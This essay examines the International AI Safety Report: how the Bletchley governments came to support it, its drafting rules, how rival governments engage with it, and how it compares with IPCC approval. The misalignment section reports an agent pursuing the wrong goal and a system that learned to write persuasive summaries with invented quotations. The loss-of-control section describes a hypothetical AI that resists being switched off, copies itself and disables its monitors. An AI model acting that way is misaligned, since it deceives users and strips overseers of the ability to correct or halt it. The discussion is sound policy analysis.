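# The International AI Safety Report and its use by rival governments

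## What the report is and what would make it a shared baseline

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they bring and how far the available methods reduce those risks. It is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Work began shortly after the governments at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 agreed to support the report (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). The British government commissioned Bengio, owns the copyright and supplies much of the secretariat, but his writing team has full discretion over the text.

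The series so far consists of five documents. An interim report came out in May 2024 for an AI summit in Seoul, and the first full report came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Two short papers called Key Updates followed later that year, both under the title *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The October update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks, and the November update (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. It had guidance from over 100 experts, while the first full report had 96 contributors.

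All five reports summarise existing research. The writers judge how reliable other people's measurements, arguments and forecasts are, and run no experiments of their own. The founding rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), require them to say where experts agree, and where and why they disagree, and forbid them to recommend policies. A synthesis can only be as current as the research it summarises. The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, and Bengio introduced the Key Updates because he thought AI was moving too quickly for one publication a year.

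A government with its own scientists could read the same papers, but it cannot by itself produce an account that foreign experts, including some nominated by its rivals, commented on before publication.

### General-purpose AI, misalignment and loss of control

Every edition covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A familiar example is a chatbot that writes software, translates text and summarises contracts. Narrow AI does one thing, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The boundary is looser than these definitions suggest. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt it to many tasks. At Bletchley, the governments used the term "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose AI of the day.

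Misalignment is a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. The term doesn't imply malice or consciousness. In one experiment that both full reports describe, researchers trained an AI agent on a video game in which a coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had taught the agent to reach a location, and nobody could have distinguished this from fetching the coin until the coin moved. Faulty feedback can also produce misalignment. Bengio describes a study in which people short of time rated an AI system's summaries of texts. Training on their ratings made the summaries more convincing but less accurate, and the raters mistook invented quotations for real ones.

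Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. "Control" here means that people can oversee a system and can adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. The simplest example in the 2025 report is a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. As one researcher put it, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead," so anything that makes the machine harder to switch off serves its goal, even though no one asked for that and the machine has no fear. Someone could still stop a machine in a kitchen by unplugging it, but that would not work on a system that runs on rented computers in several countries, can copy itself to new ones and can disable the software that monitors it.

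According to both full reports, no system could do this at the time of publication. Experts disagree about the future. Bengio records that some consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. They also disagree about the consequences. Some researchers think it could end in human extinction, but Bengio also notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

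### Why it could matter that rivals share an account of this risk

This disagreement concerns diplomats as well as engineers because of competition. Bengio writes that companies or countries in a race may accept larger risks to stay ahead, and if avoiding loss of control takes a great deal of work, intense competition makes it less likely that anyone will do enough of it. Whoever slows down bears the disadvantage of doing so, while a system outside anyone's control could harm countries other than the one that built it.

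Bengio argued in a February 2026 interview with Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that this gives countries a rational interest in an agreement: "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa, right?" He was speaking as a researcher, not as chair, and cited the management of nuclear risks as the precedent. His argument is a sound reason for a country to want its rival bound by rules, but the country could want this without expecting the rival to comply.

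A small example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Two governments, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint means advancing only as fast as they can check that their systems stay under control. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A government that races alone gains a lead but risks losing control of its own system, so it scores 3, less than the 4 it would score if both held back. If it holds back alone, it falls behind and is still exposed to an accident by its rival, so it scores 0.

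If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability p, A's average payoff is 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing. Restraint does at least as well as racing only if 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3.

In this example, A already takes the danger seriously, which is why racing alone scores below mutual restraint. A will still race unless it thinks the odds that B will show restraint are at least two to one. Suppose both governments have privately accepted the research on loss of control, but each thinks there is at most a 50% chance that the other has, and each expects an unconvinced rival to race. Then p is at most 1/2. Even at 1/2, racing earns 2.5 and restraint earns 2, so both race and get 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 4 each. Both governments reasoned soundly, but neither knew that the other had accepted the research.

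A government's private belief about the risk still matters, because it determines whether the government prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Suppose the lead is worth 5 to a government that wins it safely, and losing control is worth −5. If the chance of losing control is one in five, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5, or 3, the figure in the table. If the chance is one in twenty, racing alone is worth 4.5, which is more than mutual restraint is worth. With the other payoffs unchanged, no assurance about B could then persuade A to hold back. Game theorists call the situation in the table an assurance game and this second one a prisoner's dilemma. The first becomes the second when the chance of losing control falls below one in ten.

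That is awkward for a report whose contributors disagree about this probability. Two governments could accept the passage in which Bengio records the range of expert opinion and still settle on opposite sides of the line. They would share an account of the uncertainty. This is useful because it gives negotiators a common vocabulary and a common list of what nobody knows yet, but it is less than a shared estimate of the danger.

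The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs used here. If A saw a race between both sides as being as bad as being left behind, with a payoff of 0 instead of 2, it would do best to restrain itself whatever it thought B would do, and private conviction would be enough. A government might also grow confident in its rival by other means, such as inspection. A scientific review cannot check anyone's conduct, but it could give both governments the same findings to accept, in a form that lets each see whether the other has accepted them.

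### Four levels of commitment, and what would show each

A shared baseline is a set of findings that rival governments accept, act on, and know the others accept. Governments engage with the report in ways that fall well short of this, and the different kinds of engagement are easy to confuse.

The least demanding is support for producing the report. A government could show this by backing the project in a summit text or by providing money or staff. The main evidence of this kind is the agreement at Bletchley, but it came before any of the report was written, so it cannot count as agreement with its contents.

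The next step is nomination to the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD name its members, and the published list is the evidence of their nominations. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page, as updated on 4 July 2025, lists Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for China and Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, for the United States. Australia and the Philippines had yet to name anyone.

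A name on the panel list is limited evidence that a government endorses the report, because the panel's role is advisory. Under the UK government's 2024 rules, Bengio has final say over the text, and panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their differing views noted in a footnote or an appendix. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as technical feedback only. The UK government page does say that panel members will share and promote the findings in their own countries, which comes close to endorsement. But that task falls to the nominees, some of whom are academics with no authority to commit a government.

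A government endorses the report when someone who can speak for it publicly accepts or welcomes the findings. Being listed as a supporter is not enough, because of the disclaimers at the front of the report. Bengio cautions in the 2025 edition that the text does not represent the views of any government that supported it, and the 2026 wording is slightly softer, "does not necessarily represent". Ministers' forewords are better evidence of endorsement. Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of Britain wrote one together for the 2025 edition, and Kanishka Narayan of Britain and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India each wrote one for 2026.

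Even the four ministers' statements vary in strength. Praising a landmark exercise in cooperation commits a minister to little, whereas Vaishnaw endorses a finding when he writes, in his own name, that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are still immature. None of the four mentions loss of control, so a government can welcome the report without taking a position on the risk that the payoff example depends on. Publicity is an even weaker sign of agreement. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) summary page names the country's panel member and reports what "the report finds", but readers cannot tell whether the government agrees.

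Use in decisions is the hardest to establish. The evidence would be a law, regulation, budget or negotiating position for which officials gave one of the report's findings as a reason. A citation in a speech is not enough. A government action that the findings would support is also weak evidence, since the government may have its own scientists who read the same literature, and it may have acted for reasons of industry or defence. The most convincing evidence would be a record showing that officials changed a plan after reading the report, and why.

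Governments need not reach these levels in order. A ministry could rely on the findings without praising them, and a government without a nominee could endorse the whole report. Whether a government has a nominee is therefore weak evidence of what it believes.

The last condition, that each rival knows the other accepts the findings, needs its own evidence. A joint statement in which both governments accepted a named finding would meet it. So would separate public endorsements, provided each government showed that it had noticed the other's and believed it was sincere. Panel meetings help less. A Chinese and an American nominee may learn a good deal about each other's views there, but their governments do not yet know what the two have learned. If a government secretly slowed a dangerous project because of the report, it would have made the fullest use of the findings, but its rival would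 not see the change and so would have no reason to revise p.

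## How the Bletchley governments came to support the report, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day he met President Biden in Washington. A week earlier, dozens of experts had warned that AI could endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons could. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, promised a meeting of "key countries", companies and researchers. The government expected "likeminded allies and companies" to develop the international framework for safe AI. It mentioned China only as one of the two countries ahead of Britain in AI.

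By July Sunak was facing calls to invite Beijing, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023). The formal invitation came after weeks of speculation, though the defence think tank RUSI noted in *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse* that it was still unclear how much of the summit China could join. The invitation came at an awkward time, as British police had recently arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, one of several security rows with Beijing. The Independent attributed the invitation to China's standing as a technology superpower.

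Liz Truss, Sunak's immediate predecessor as prime minister, made the best-known case against inviting China in a letter the week before the summit. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, as *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* reported. She also cited the government's 2020 decision to strip the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quoted her as writing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit.

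Sunak replied at the Royal Society on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), that no strategy could be serious without "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". That answers the case for leaving China out of the conversation, but not the point about trust, since a country can attend a summit and still break its promises. Trust matters little, however, when an agreement contains hardly any promises, and Sunak proposed such an agreement in the same speech. He wanted the countries and organisations at the summit to nominate a panel of experts to publish a report on the state of AI science. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. He also said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and acknowledged that some experts think this will never happen.

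Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, confirmed that day that China had accepted the invitation (LBC, *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, 2023). Most later assessments favoured Sunak. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, called the invitation politically challenging but ultimately correct. Carnegie had a stake in the summit, because its staff had worked with the British on parts of it and had argued for an international panel of experts, as Cuéllar, then its president, wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023).

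### Raimondo and Wu at the opening session

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke from the same stage on 1 November. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) quotes Raimondo as saying that even while nations competed vigorously, "we can and must search for global solutions to global problems". She announced a US AI Safety Institute and a formal partnership with its British counterpart. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's text of her speech, she also hoped for wider information-sharing and, eventually, "policy alignment across the globe".

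Two weeks earlier, her department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Wu appeared to have this in mind when he said that countries of every size "have equal rights to develop and use AI", in the official translation quoted by Reuters. In Henshall's TIME article *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a military affairs think tank, interpreted the remark as an allusion to the chip rules. Drexel also noted that Wu defended the open release of AI models, which benefits China and which some in the West had begun to question.

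Wu called for collaboration against unintended harms from frontier models. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK emphasised this concern in the headline of its report on his speech, *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). According to the official account, Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the delegation said that AI governance affects the fate of all humanity. It asked for more say for developing countries and for an international mechanism "with universal participation". China had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October and promoted it at Bletchley.

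Raimondo therefore wanted an institution that began with an Anglo-American partnership and then expanded, while Wu wanted one that included everyone from the start. A scientific review with advisers from every attending country could fit either plan, and it required no change to the chip rules.

### What the Declaration says about control

China and the United States both signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that day. The governments used "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and also for some narrow systems with harmful capabilities. The threshold moves over time, since any model leaves the frontier once better ones overtake it.

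The governments wrote that "substantial risks may arise" from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". One reason they gave was that nobody fully understands the capabilities of these models, which makes the risks hard to predict. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control. They also accepted that the most significant capabilities could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Bloomberg had reported in October that Britain was seeking language of this kind (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"*).

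This was a joint public statement by the rivals about the risk of AI not following human intentions, and each knew the other had signed it. No other document from the summit comes as close to a shared baseline. But "issues of control" is much broader than loss of control. It would include the agent that ran to the coin's old position, which anyone could have switched off. The word "may" also doesn't specify a probability. A government that put the chance of losing control at one in five and one that put it at one in a thousand could both sign the sentence, even though they would make opposite choices about racing in the previous section's payoff example.

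*Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) uses the stronger phrase, "loss of control", but has less authority. In it, the UK reported that participants had found this risk, along with misuse and sudden leaps in capability, particularly pressing. The roughly 150 participants included company executives and academics. The UK wrote the summary in its own name, and neither China nor the United States signed it.

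The governments were less guarded about science than about policy. The first item on their agenda for frontier risk was to identify risks of shared concern and build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of them. The second was policy, on which they would collaborate "as appropriate" while recognising that national approaches might differ. Elsewhere in the Declaration they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", where "as appropriate" qualifies only "act". The Declaration does not mention Bengio, an expert panel or a report, all of which came up the next day.

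### The Chair's statement of 2 November

In *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a document of about a page, the UK, as chair of the summit, announced that the countries represented "have agreed to support the development" of an international, independent and inclusive report on frontier AI. The UK itself "has commissioned" Bengio to chair the report and will set up the secretariat. An Expert Advisory Panel, with representatives from the attending countries and other partners, will advise him.

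The other governments agreed to support a report that Britain had commissioned and would staff. The statement did not commit them to contribute money, name an adviser by a set date or respond to the findings. Britain also set the limits that still apply to the report, which summarises existing research without making "policy or regulatory recommendations" and leaves each government to decide what, if anything, to do with it.

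Sunak described the agreement in stronger terms than the written statement that afternoon, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). "The whole international community has agreed", he said, and every country "has committed to nominate experts". The written statement describes who would sit on the panel but does not commit countries to nominate anyone. In practice the work could continue with empty seats, as it did in July 2025, when the seats for Australia and the Philippines were vacant.

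The statement also refers to a single report, due before the next AI safety summit. But its stated purpose was to sustain a shared understanding "as capabilities continue to increase", which a single report could not do. Sunak also spoke of an "inaugural" report. Cuéllar hoped that the scientists' panel would be the first step towards a permanent organisation, but the governments left this open. Anyone who cites Bletchley as the mandate for the 2026 edition is relying more on the agreement's purpose than on its terms.

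China's part is also uncertain. The UK dated the agreement to 2 November and did not list China among the participants in Sunak's meeting that day. VOA reported that China took no part in the second day. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, the Chinese science ministry said on 3 November that Wu had been present, and a British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries. The ministry was in a position to know and Britain did not contradict it, so its account is probably right. It is less clear which session he joined. According to the UK's summary, digital ministers separately committed to work together on the report. As a vice minister, Wu might have sat with them instead of with the heads of government, but that is a guess.

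The public evidence that China agreed on that day is a British statement, which China could have disputed. China's later decision to name an adviser makes Britain's account more credible.

### Counting the countries

Numbers between 28 and "more than 30" circulate for the governments behind the report, because people have counted different acts.

| Act | Countries | European Union |
|---|---|---|
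| Signing the Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 | also signed |
| Agreeing to support the report, 2 November 2023 | 29 | also agreed |
| Joining the Declaration, after New Zealand did so in October 2024 | 29 | also signed |
| Putting forward experts, as counted in January 2025 | 30 | counted separately |
| "Mandating" the report, as counted in January 2025 | more than 30 | not specified |

The first two rows differ only in Mexico, which is on the report's list but not the Declaration's. The report's list has 30 names, including the EU. The 28 governments that ministers reported to Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) were those that had signed the Declaration.

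Both January 2025 figures come from a UK government press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, which refers to 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries", along with the UN, the EU and the OECD. That wording combines two groups, the governments' nominees and Bengio's writers. The 30 nominating countries may also not be the 30 names from Bletchley, because one of those names was the EU and the Chair's statement had opened the panel to partner countries that were not at the summit.

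The phrase "mandated by more than 30 countries" is harder to trace because the release does not list them. Adding New Zealand and the EU to the 29 countries at Bletchley gives 31, and the UK did use "countries" to include international organisations in the Bletchley documents. But New Zealand joined the Declaration, which does not mention the report. Officials may instead have added governments that named an adviser but were not at Bletchley.

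Britain commissioned the report, and 28 other countries and the EU agreed to support its development, so it is inaccurate to say that thirty governments commissioned it. "Mandated" is defensible if it means only that agreement. Because the project depends on Britain for its staff, it was able to survive the United States' loss of interest, and the second report came out in 2026 without an American nominee. The project would be at far greater risk if Britain lost interest.

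### Why both rivals could accept it

Sunak announced a second agreement on the same day. Under *Safety Testing* (2023), governments and AI companies would work together to test new models before and after release. The participants were the EU, ten countries including the United States and Britain, and companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Cuéllar wrote a week later that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had all signed the commitment on testing, but none of them is on the list of participants. He may have confused the agreement with the Declaration.

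The scientific review was the part of the second day's work that both rivals supported. One explanation, which the terms support, is that it bound nobody. A government could lend its name, spend nothing and ignore the result. Participants at the summit also raised more demanding ideas, such as treating models as dangerous until proven safe, but put them off to later meetings.

The testing agreement also hardly bound anyone. Its governments "plan" to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and it has no penalties. Freedom from obligation therefore does not by itself explain why China supported the report but did not join the testing agreement. Testing differed from the report because it involved access to unreleased models, which would be examined for national security risks, with results shared where this was safe. The agreement also refers to cooperation among governments "with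 aligned interests". A review of published research gives no government access to a rival's models. This also answers Truss's comparison with Huawei, which was a worry about letting China into sensitive systems.

China's absence from the testing list does not show that it refused to join, because Britain may never have offered it a place. Dowden had said on 1 November that some sessions were for "like-minded countries", so "it might not be appropriate for China to join". China's ministry would not tell Reuters why it had not backed the plan. If Britain made no offer, the two lists reflect the host's choice of partners as much as China's preferences.

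Analysts disagreed about whether such limited agreements could lead to further cooperation. Drexel told Henshall that Beijing might be joining safety talks partly to gain time for its own AI development. He added that American diplomats complained that China put its rivalry with the United States ahead of common concerns, above all climate. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative responded by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, on which Washington and Moscow cooperated despite bad relations. His example shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow shared interest, but it is weaker support for the Bletchley approach because the treaty, unlike the review, imposed obligations.

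Governments gave up little by supporting the review, which also limited what each rival could learn from the other's support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington thought there was a 50% chance that Beijing took loss of control seriously, and that a convinced Chinese government would have supported the review with probability 0.95 and an unconvinced one with probability 0.90. After seeing China's support, Washington should raise its estimate to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. For the estimate to reach the two-thirds needed for restraint in the earlier example, an unconvinced government would have to be half as likely as a convinced one to support the review, but the terms offered at Bletchley gave it little reason to refuse.

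## The rules for writing it, and the part governments play, 2023 to 2024

On 1 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, joined Bengio in Montréal to present the Expert Advisory Panel. Her department published the rules for writing the report the same day. The rules were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to the UK government's press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. In the same release, Bengio promised that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". However, the rules gave governments no part in the writing. Each government could nominate someone to comment on drafts, and Bengio would decide what to do with the comments.

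It is unclear how much say other governments had over the rules. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that Britain had set them unilaterally. Their paper grew out of a July 2024 workshop run by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The UK government later described the rules as agreed by the Chair and the panel. Both accounts could be true, since Britain published the rules on the day it announced the panel, and the members may then have accepted a text they had not helped to write.

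### From scope to publication

The UK government's rules gave Bengio the final say on the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording. He had to settle the scope first. Bengio (2024) recalled in his foreword to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, that panel members commented on the scope early on. He limited it to general-purpose AI.

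The report's scope is partly a political choice. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that a report limited to the risks of advanced AI could frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, and suggested that these might include China and France. A broader report would interest more governments, but it would take longer and give them more to argue about. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) later narrowed the scope further, leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

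Bengio appointed sixteen writers for the interim report and a larger group of senior advisers to guide them. The writers could cite papers that had not been peer-reviewed, but only high-quality ones, because the field moves too fast to wait for review. They marked work by AI companies with an asterisk in the references. They had no way to use classified or proprietary data, which Pouget and colleagues counted as a limitation. This is a serious limitation for assessing loss of control, because the companies hold much of the latest evidence about their most capable systems.

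The interim report received little outside review. Bengio consulted a few civil society organisations and excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the panel was Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. For the full report of January 2025, Bengio opened the review to more than a dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Zhipu. For the 2026 edition, specialists read early drafts of individual parts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. This time the industry reviewers included no Chinese companies.

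The panel had to meet at least twice while each report was being written, with Bengio as chair. The secretariat, hosted by the UK's AI Safety Institute, collected members' comments and coordinated the edits, so British officials handled the comments of every other government's nominee. The UK government maintains that no government influenced the content. Pouget and colleagues criticised other parts of the process but considered the secretariat's expertise a strength.

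When panel members disagreed, Bengio and the secretariat first had to seek consensus. If meetings failed to produce it, Bengio decided, so no member could force a sentence to be removed. The rules promised members who still objected to the near-final draft "the option for their differing views to be noted". Only Ireland's nominee used this option in 2024. Some of the other 31 presumably agreed with the text, while others may have decided that a dissent under their own name was not worth the trouble.

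Bengio could then publish without anyone's approval. The rules called for one version in the second quarter of 2024 and another in the fourth. The interim report came out on time, in May, but the full report slipped to January 2025. After work on it stopped on 5 December but before it was published, OpenAI announced strong test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them in his own name.

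In the 2024 and 2025 editions, the disclaimer about governments' views also covers the Chair, Bengio, and every individual contributor. This makes sense for a report describing a disputed field, since no single contributor would endorse every sentence. Taken literally, it is odd, because Bengio has ultimate responsibility for a text that supposedly does not express his views.

The 2024 rules covered only the two versions of the first report, and the UK government was supposed to review the rules before any further edition. By July 2025 it had changed only the list of members on its web page for the rules. Practice changed more than the published rules. The OECD gained a seat on the panel, and companies began reviewing drafts. In 2024 the panel was to "advise the Chair on the content", but by 2026 it had provided "technical feedback only".

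### Whether nominees spoke for their governments

The first panel had 32 members, one each from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, which imposed the chip restrictions on China.

The rules call the members "nominated representatives" without specifying whether they should follow instructions from their governments or give their own opinions. Governments seem to have understood the job differently. Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates chose ministry officials, while Brazil, Chile and India chose academics. Khan, as an official, was well placed to pass on his department's comments. Zeng may have had more room to speak as a scientist, but the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution, so his post does not show whether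 he spoke for himself or for his government. Outside the panel, he and Bengio co-wrote a 2025 paper with Garfinkel, Ng and colleagues, which gives Zeng's affiliation as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

Official descriptions of the panel add to the confusion. The Australian government calls its first nominee, Bronwyn Fox, "Australia's representative". The UK government wrote that the panel had "overseen" the interim report. A press release for the November 2025 Key Update, which AAP carried as *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, described the report as "backed by" the panel. The rules gave members no power to order changes to the report, as "overseen" implies, and did not require them to agree with it, as "backed by" implies.

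A nominee's comment therefore shows what one informed person in that country thought, and perhaps what a ministry thought, but it was not a government position. Apart from the printed dissents, readers cannot tell which member asked for which change, so they cannot check whether Khan or Zeng was defending a national position.

Chinese scientists also contributed without being nominated by their government. Bengio appointed Andrew Yao, a fellow winner of the Turing Award, and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, as senior advisers, and they still held that role for the 2026 edition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an organisation based in Beijing, was one of the writers. If China had withdrawn Zeng, the report would still have had their expertise. Because the Chinese government did not nominate them, their work on the report is not evidence of what the government believes.

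### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

Governments have much more control over the IPCC's reports. Under procedures published by the IPCC (2018), experts review a draft, governments and experts review the next one, and governments then review the summary for policymakers. Governments "accept" the long scientific chapters without discussing each line, which the IPCC (2024) says signifies that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. They "approve" the short summary line by line, which Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, describe as a consensus process involving 195 governments.

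The IPCC's process is slow. In February 2022, delegates and scientists took two weeks to agree on a 35-page summary of climate impacts (Bomzan 2022, in *IPCC*). One dispute was over the phrase "losses and damages". A 2014 session in Yokohama ran nearly a day late because of contested points (Chiew 2014, in *IPCC*). Pouget and colleagues say the whole process usually takes five to seven years.

Delegates also change what the scientists wrote. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* described the week that governments spent on the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report. Relying on the only media outlet allowed to watch, EcoWatch concluded that major emitters and fossil fuel producers had weakened the message. It named Saudi Arabia and both of the rivals in AI, the United States and China, among them.

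In return, governments find it harder to dismiss the result. Velasco and colleagues credit line-by-line approval with securing political support, and note that IPCC assessments became the scientific foundation of the Paris Agreement. But approval does not commit every government to the findings. Bose and Raman (2018) report in *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* that governments adopted a summary on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018 while the United States refused to endorse its findings.

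### One sentence under both procedures

In the interim report's summary, Bengio listed "society losing control over general-purpose AI" among the risks that could emerge as capabilities advance. He added that "the likelihood of these scenarios is debated among researchers". In a hypothetical case, one government wants the reference to losing control deleted because it considers the idea speculative.

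Under the 2024 rules, China's nominee raises the point at a panel meeting. The writers reply that the sentence claims only that the risk could emerge, and already mentions the debate. Bengio can't find wording that everyone accepts, so he keeps the sentence. The nominee can then have an objection printed or say nothing. The dispute might take a few weeks, and the sentence reaches readers as the scientists wrote it. But an official in Washington can't learn Beijing's opinion from it, because even if Zeng was happy with the wording, nobody had asked his government.

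Under the IPCC's procedure, the same sentence would go into a draft summary for governments to review and then debate in a joint session. The objecting government would no longer have to persuade Bengio, because it could withhold its consent. To finish, the other delegates would have to find wording it could accept or drop the sentence. They might settle on "some researchers consider", or use the vaguer "issues of control" from the Bletchley Declaration. If the sentence survived, however, the American and Chinese delegates would each have seen the other allow it.

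Consensus can be hard to reach. Suppose 30 governments take part and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing a sentence, whatever the others offer. The chance that all 30 accept it is then 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The real chance is probably higher, because governments with similar interests tend to object together and most objectors would settle for a qualification. Even so, a few governments with strong objections may block a claim that nearly every government can accept.

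The two procedures also differ in what can be changed after the text is finished. Bengio could add his note on o3 after the writing had closed. Once governments have accepted an IPCC report, its scientists may make only minor edits and changes needed to keep the chapters consistent with the approved summary.

### The case for and against government approval

One objection to Bengio's procedure is that it commits no government to the findings, because none has approved the text. A minister who dislikes a finding can correctly say that the country's nominee only gave advice. Pouget and colleagues argued that scientific rigour alone does not win political acceptance, and that officials are more likely to accept an assessment they helped to draft. Rival governments have a further reason to want a joint approval session, because it would give each some evidence that the other had accepted the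 findings. The American refusal in 2018 shows that this evidence can be weak.

Defenders of independence can reply that if governments could veto the text, the report would include less about loss of control. Pouget and colleagues thought political interests were especially dangerous where uncertainty is great, such as when an assessment assigns likelihoods to future scenarios. They noted that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Loss of control is such a scenario, and experts disagree about its likelihood far more than climate scientists disagree about warming.

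The Bletchley documents offer a small test of this reply. The Declaration, which both rivals signed, was vaguer about control than the summary Britain issued alone, though the comparison is imperfect because Britain was also reporting the views of executives and academics. The governments did accept a warning of catastrophic harm, so negotiation does not remove every alarming statement. It seems more likely to remove the detail a government would need to decide between restraint and racing, such as how control might be lost and how probable that is.

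### Other designs

Some alternatives to the report predate it. In October 2023, Suleyman and Cuéllar (2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety that would circulate validated research and build consensus about the most important risks. They left open how to fund the panel, win broad international support and keep politics out.

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could meet all these demands, and proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with member states involved much as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write an annual report on the risks of advanced AI. This report would resemble Bengio's but have a permanent host, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. Pouget and colleagues considered three possible hosts for it.

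| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness to disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The difference in the last column is partly due to China. In 2024 it was unclear whether China would create a safety institute or whether the network would welcome one, and the OECD was unlikely to include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies, is less politically contentious but often raises money project by project. None of the three has taken over. Britain agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries choose a long-term host, and it still supplied most of the staff for the 2026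 edition.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a compromise while governments were still negotiating the panel. Experts with no current ties to government or industry would write an annual report, and their text would stand unless a council of 40 states amended it by a two-thirds majority. At least 27 states would have to agree to delete the sentence about losing control. Any member state could add a dissenting footnote. But approving the whole report would also require a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, so 14 states could withhold approval until the experts softened the sentence.

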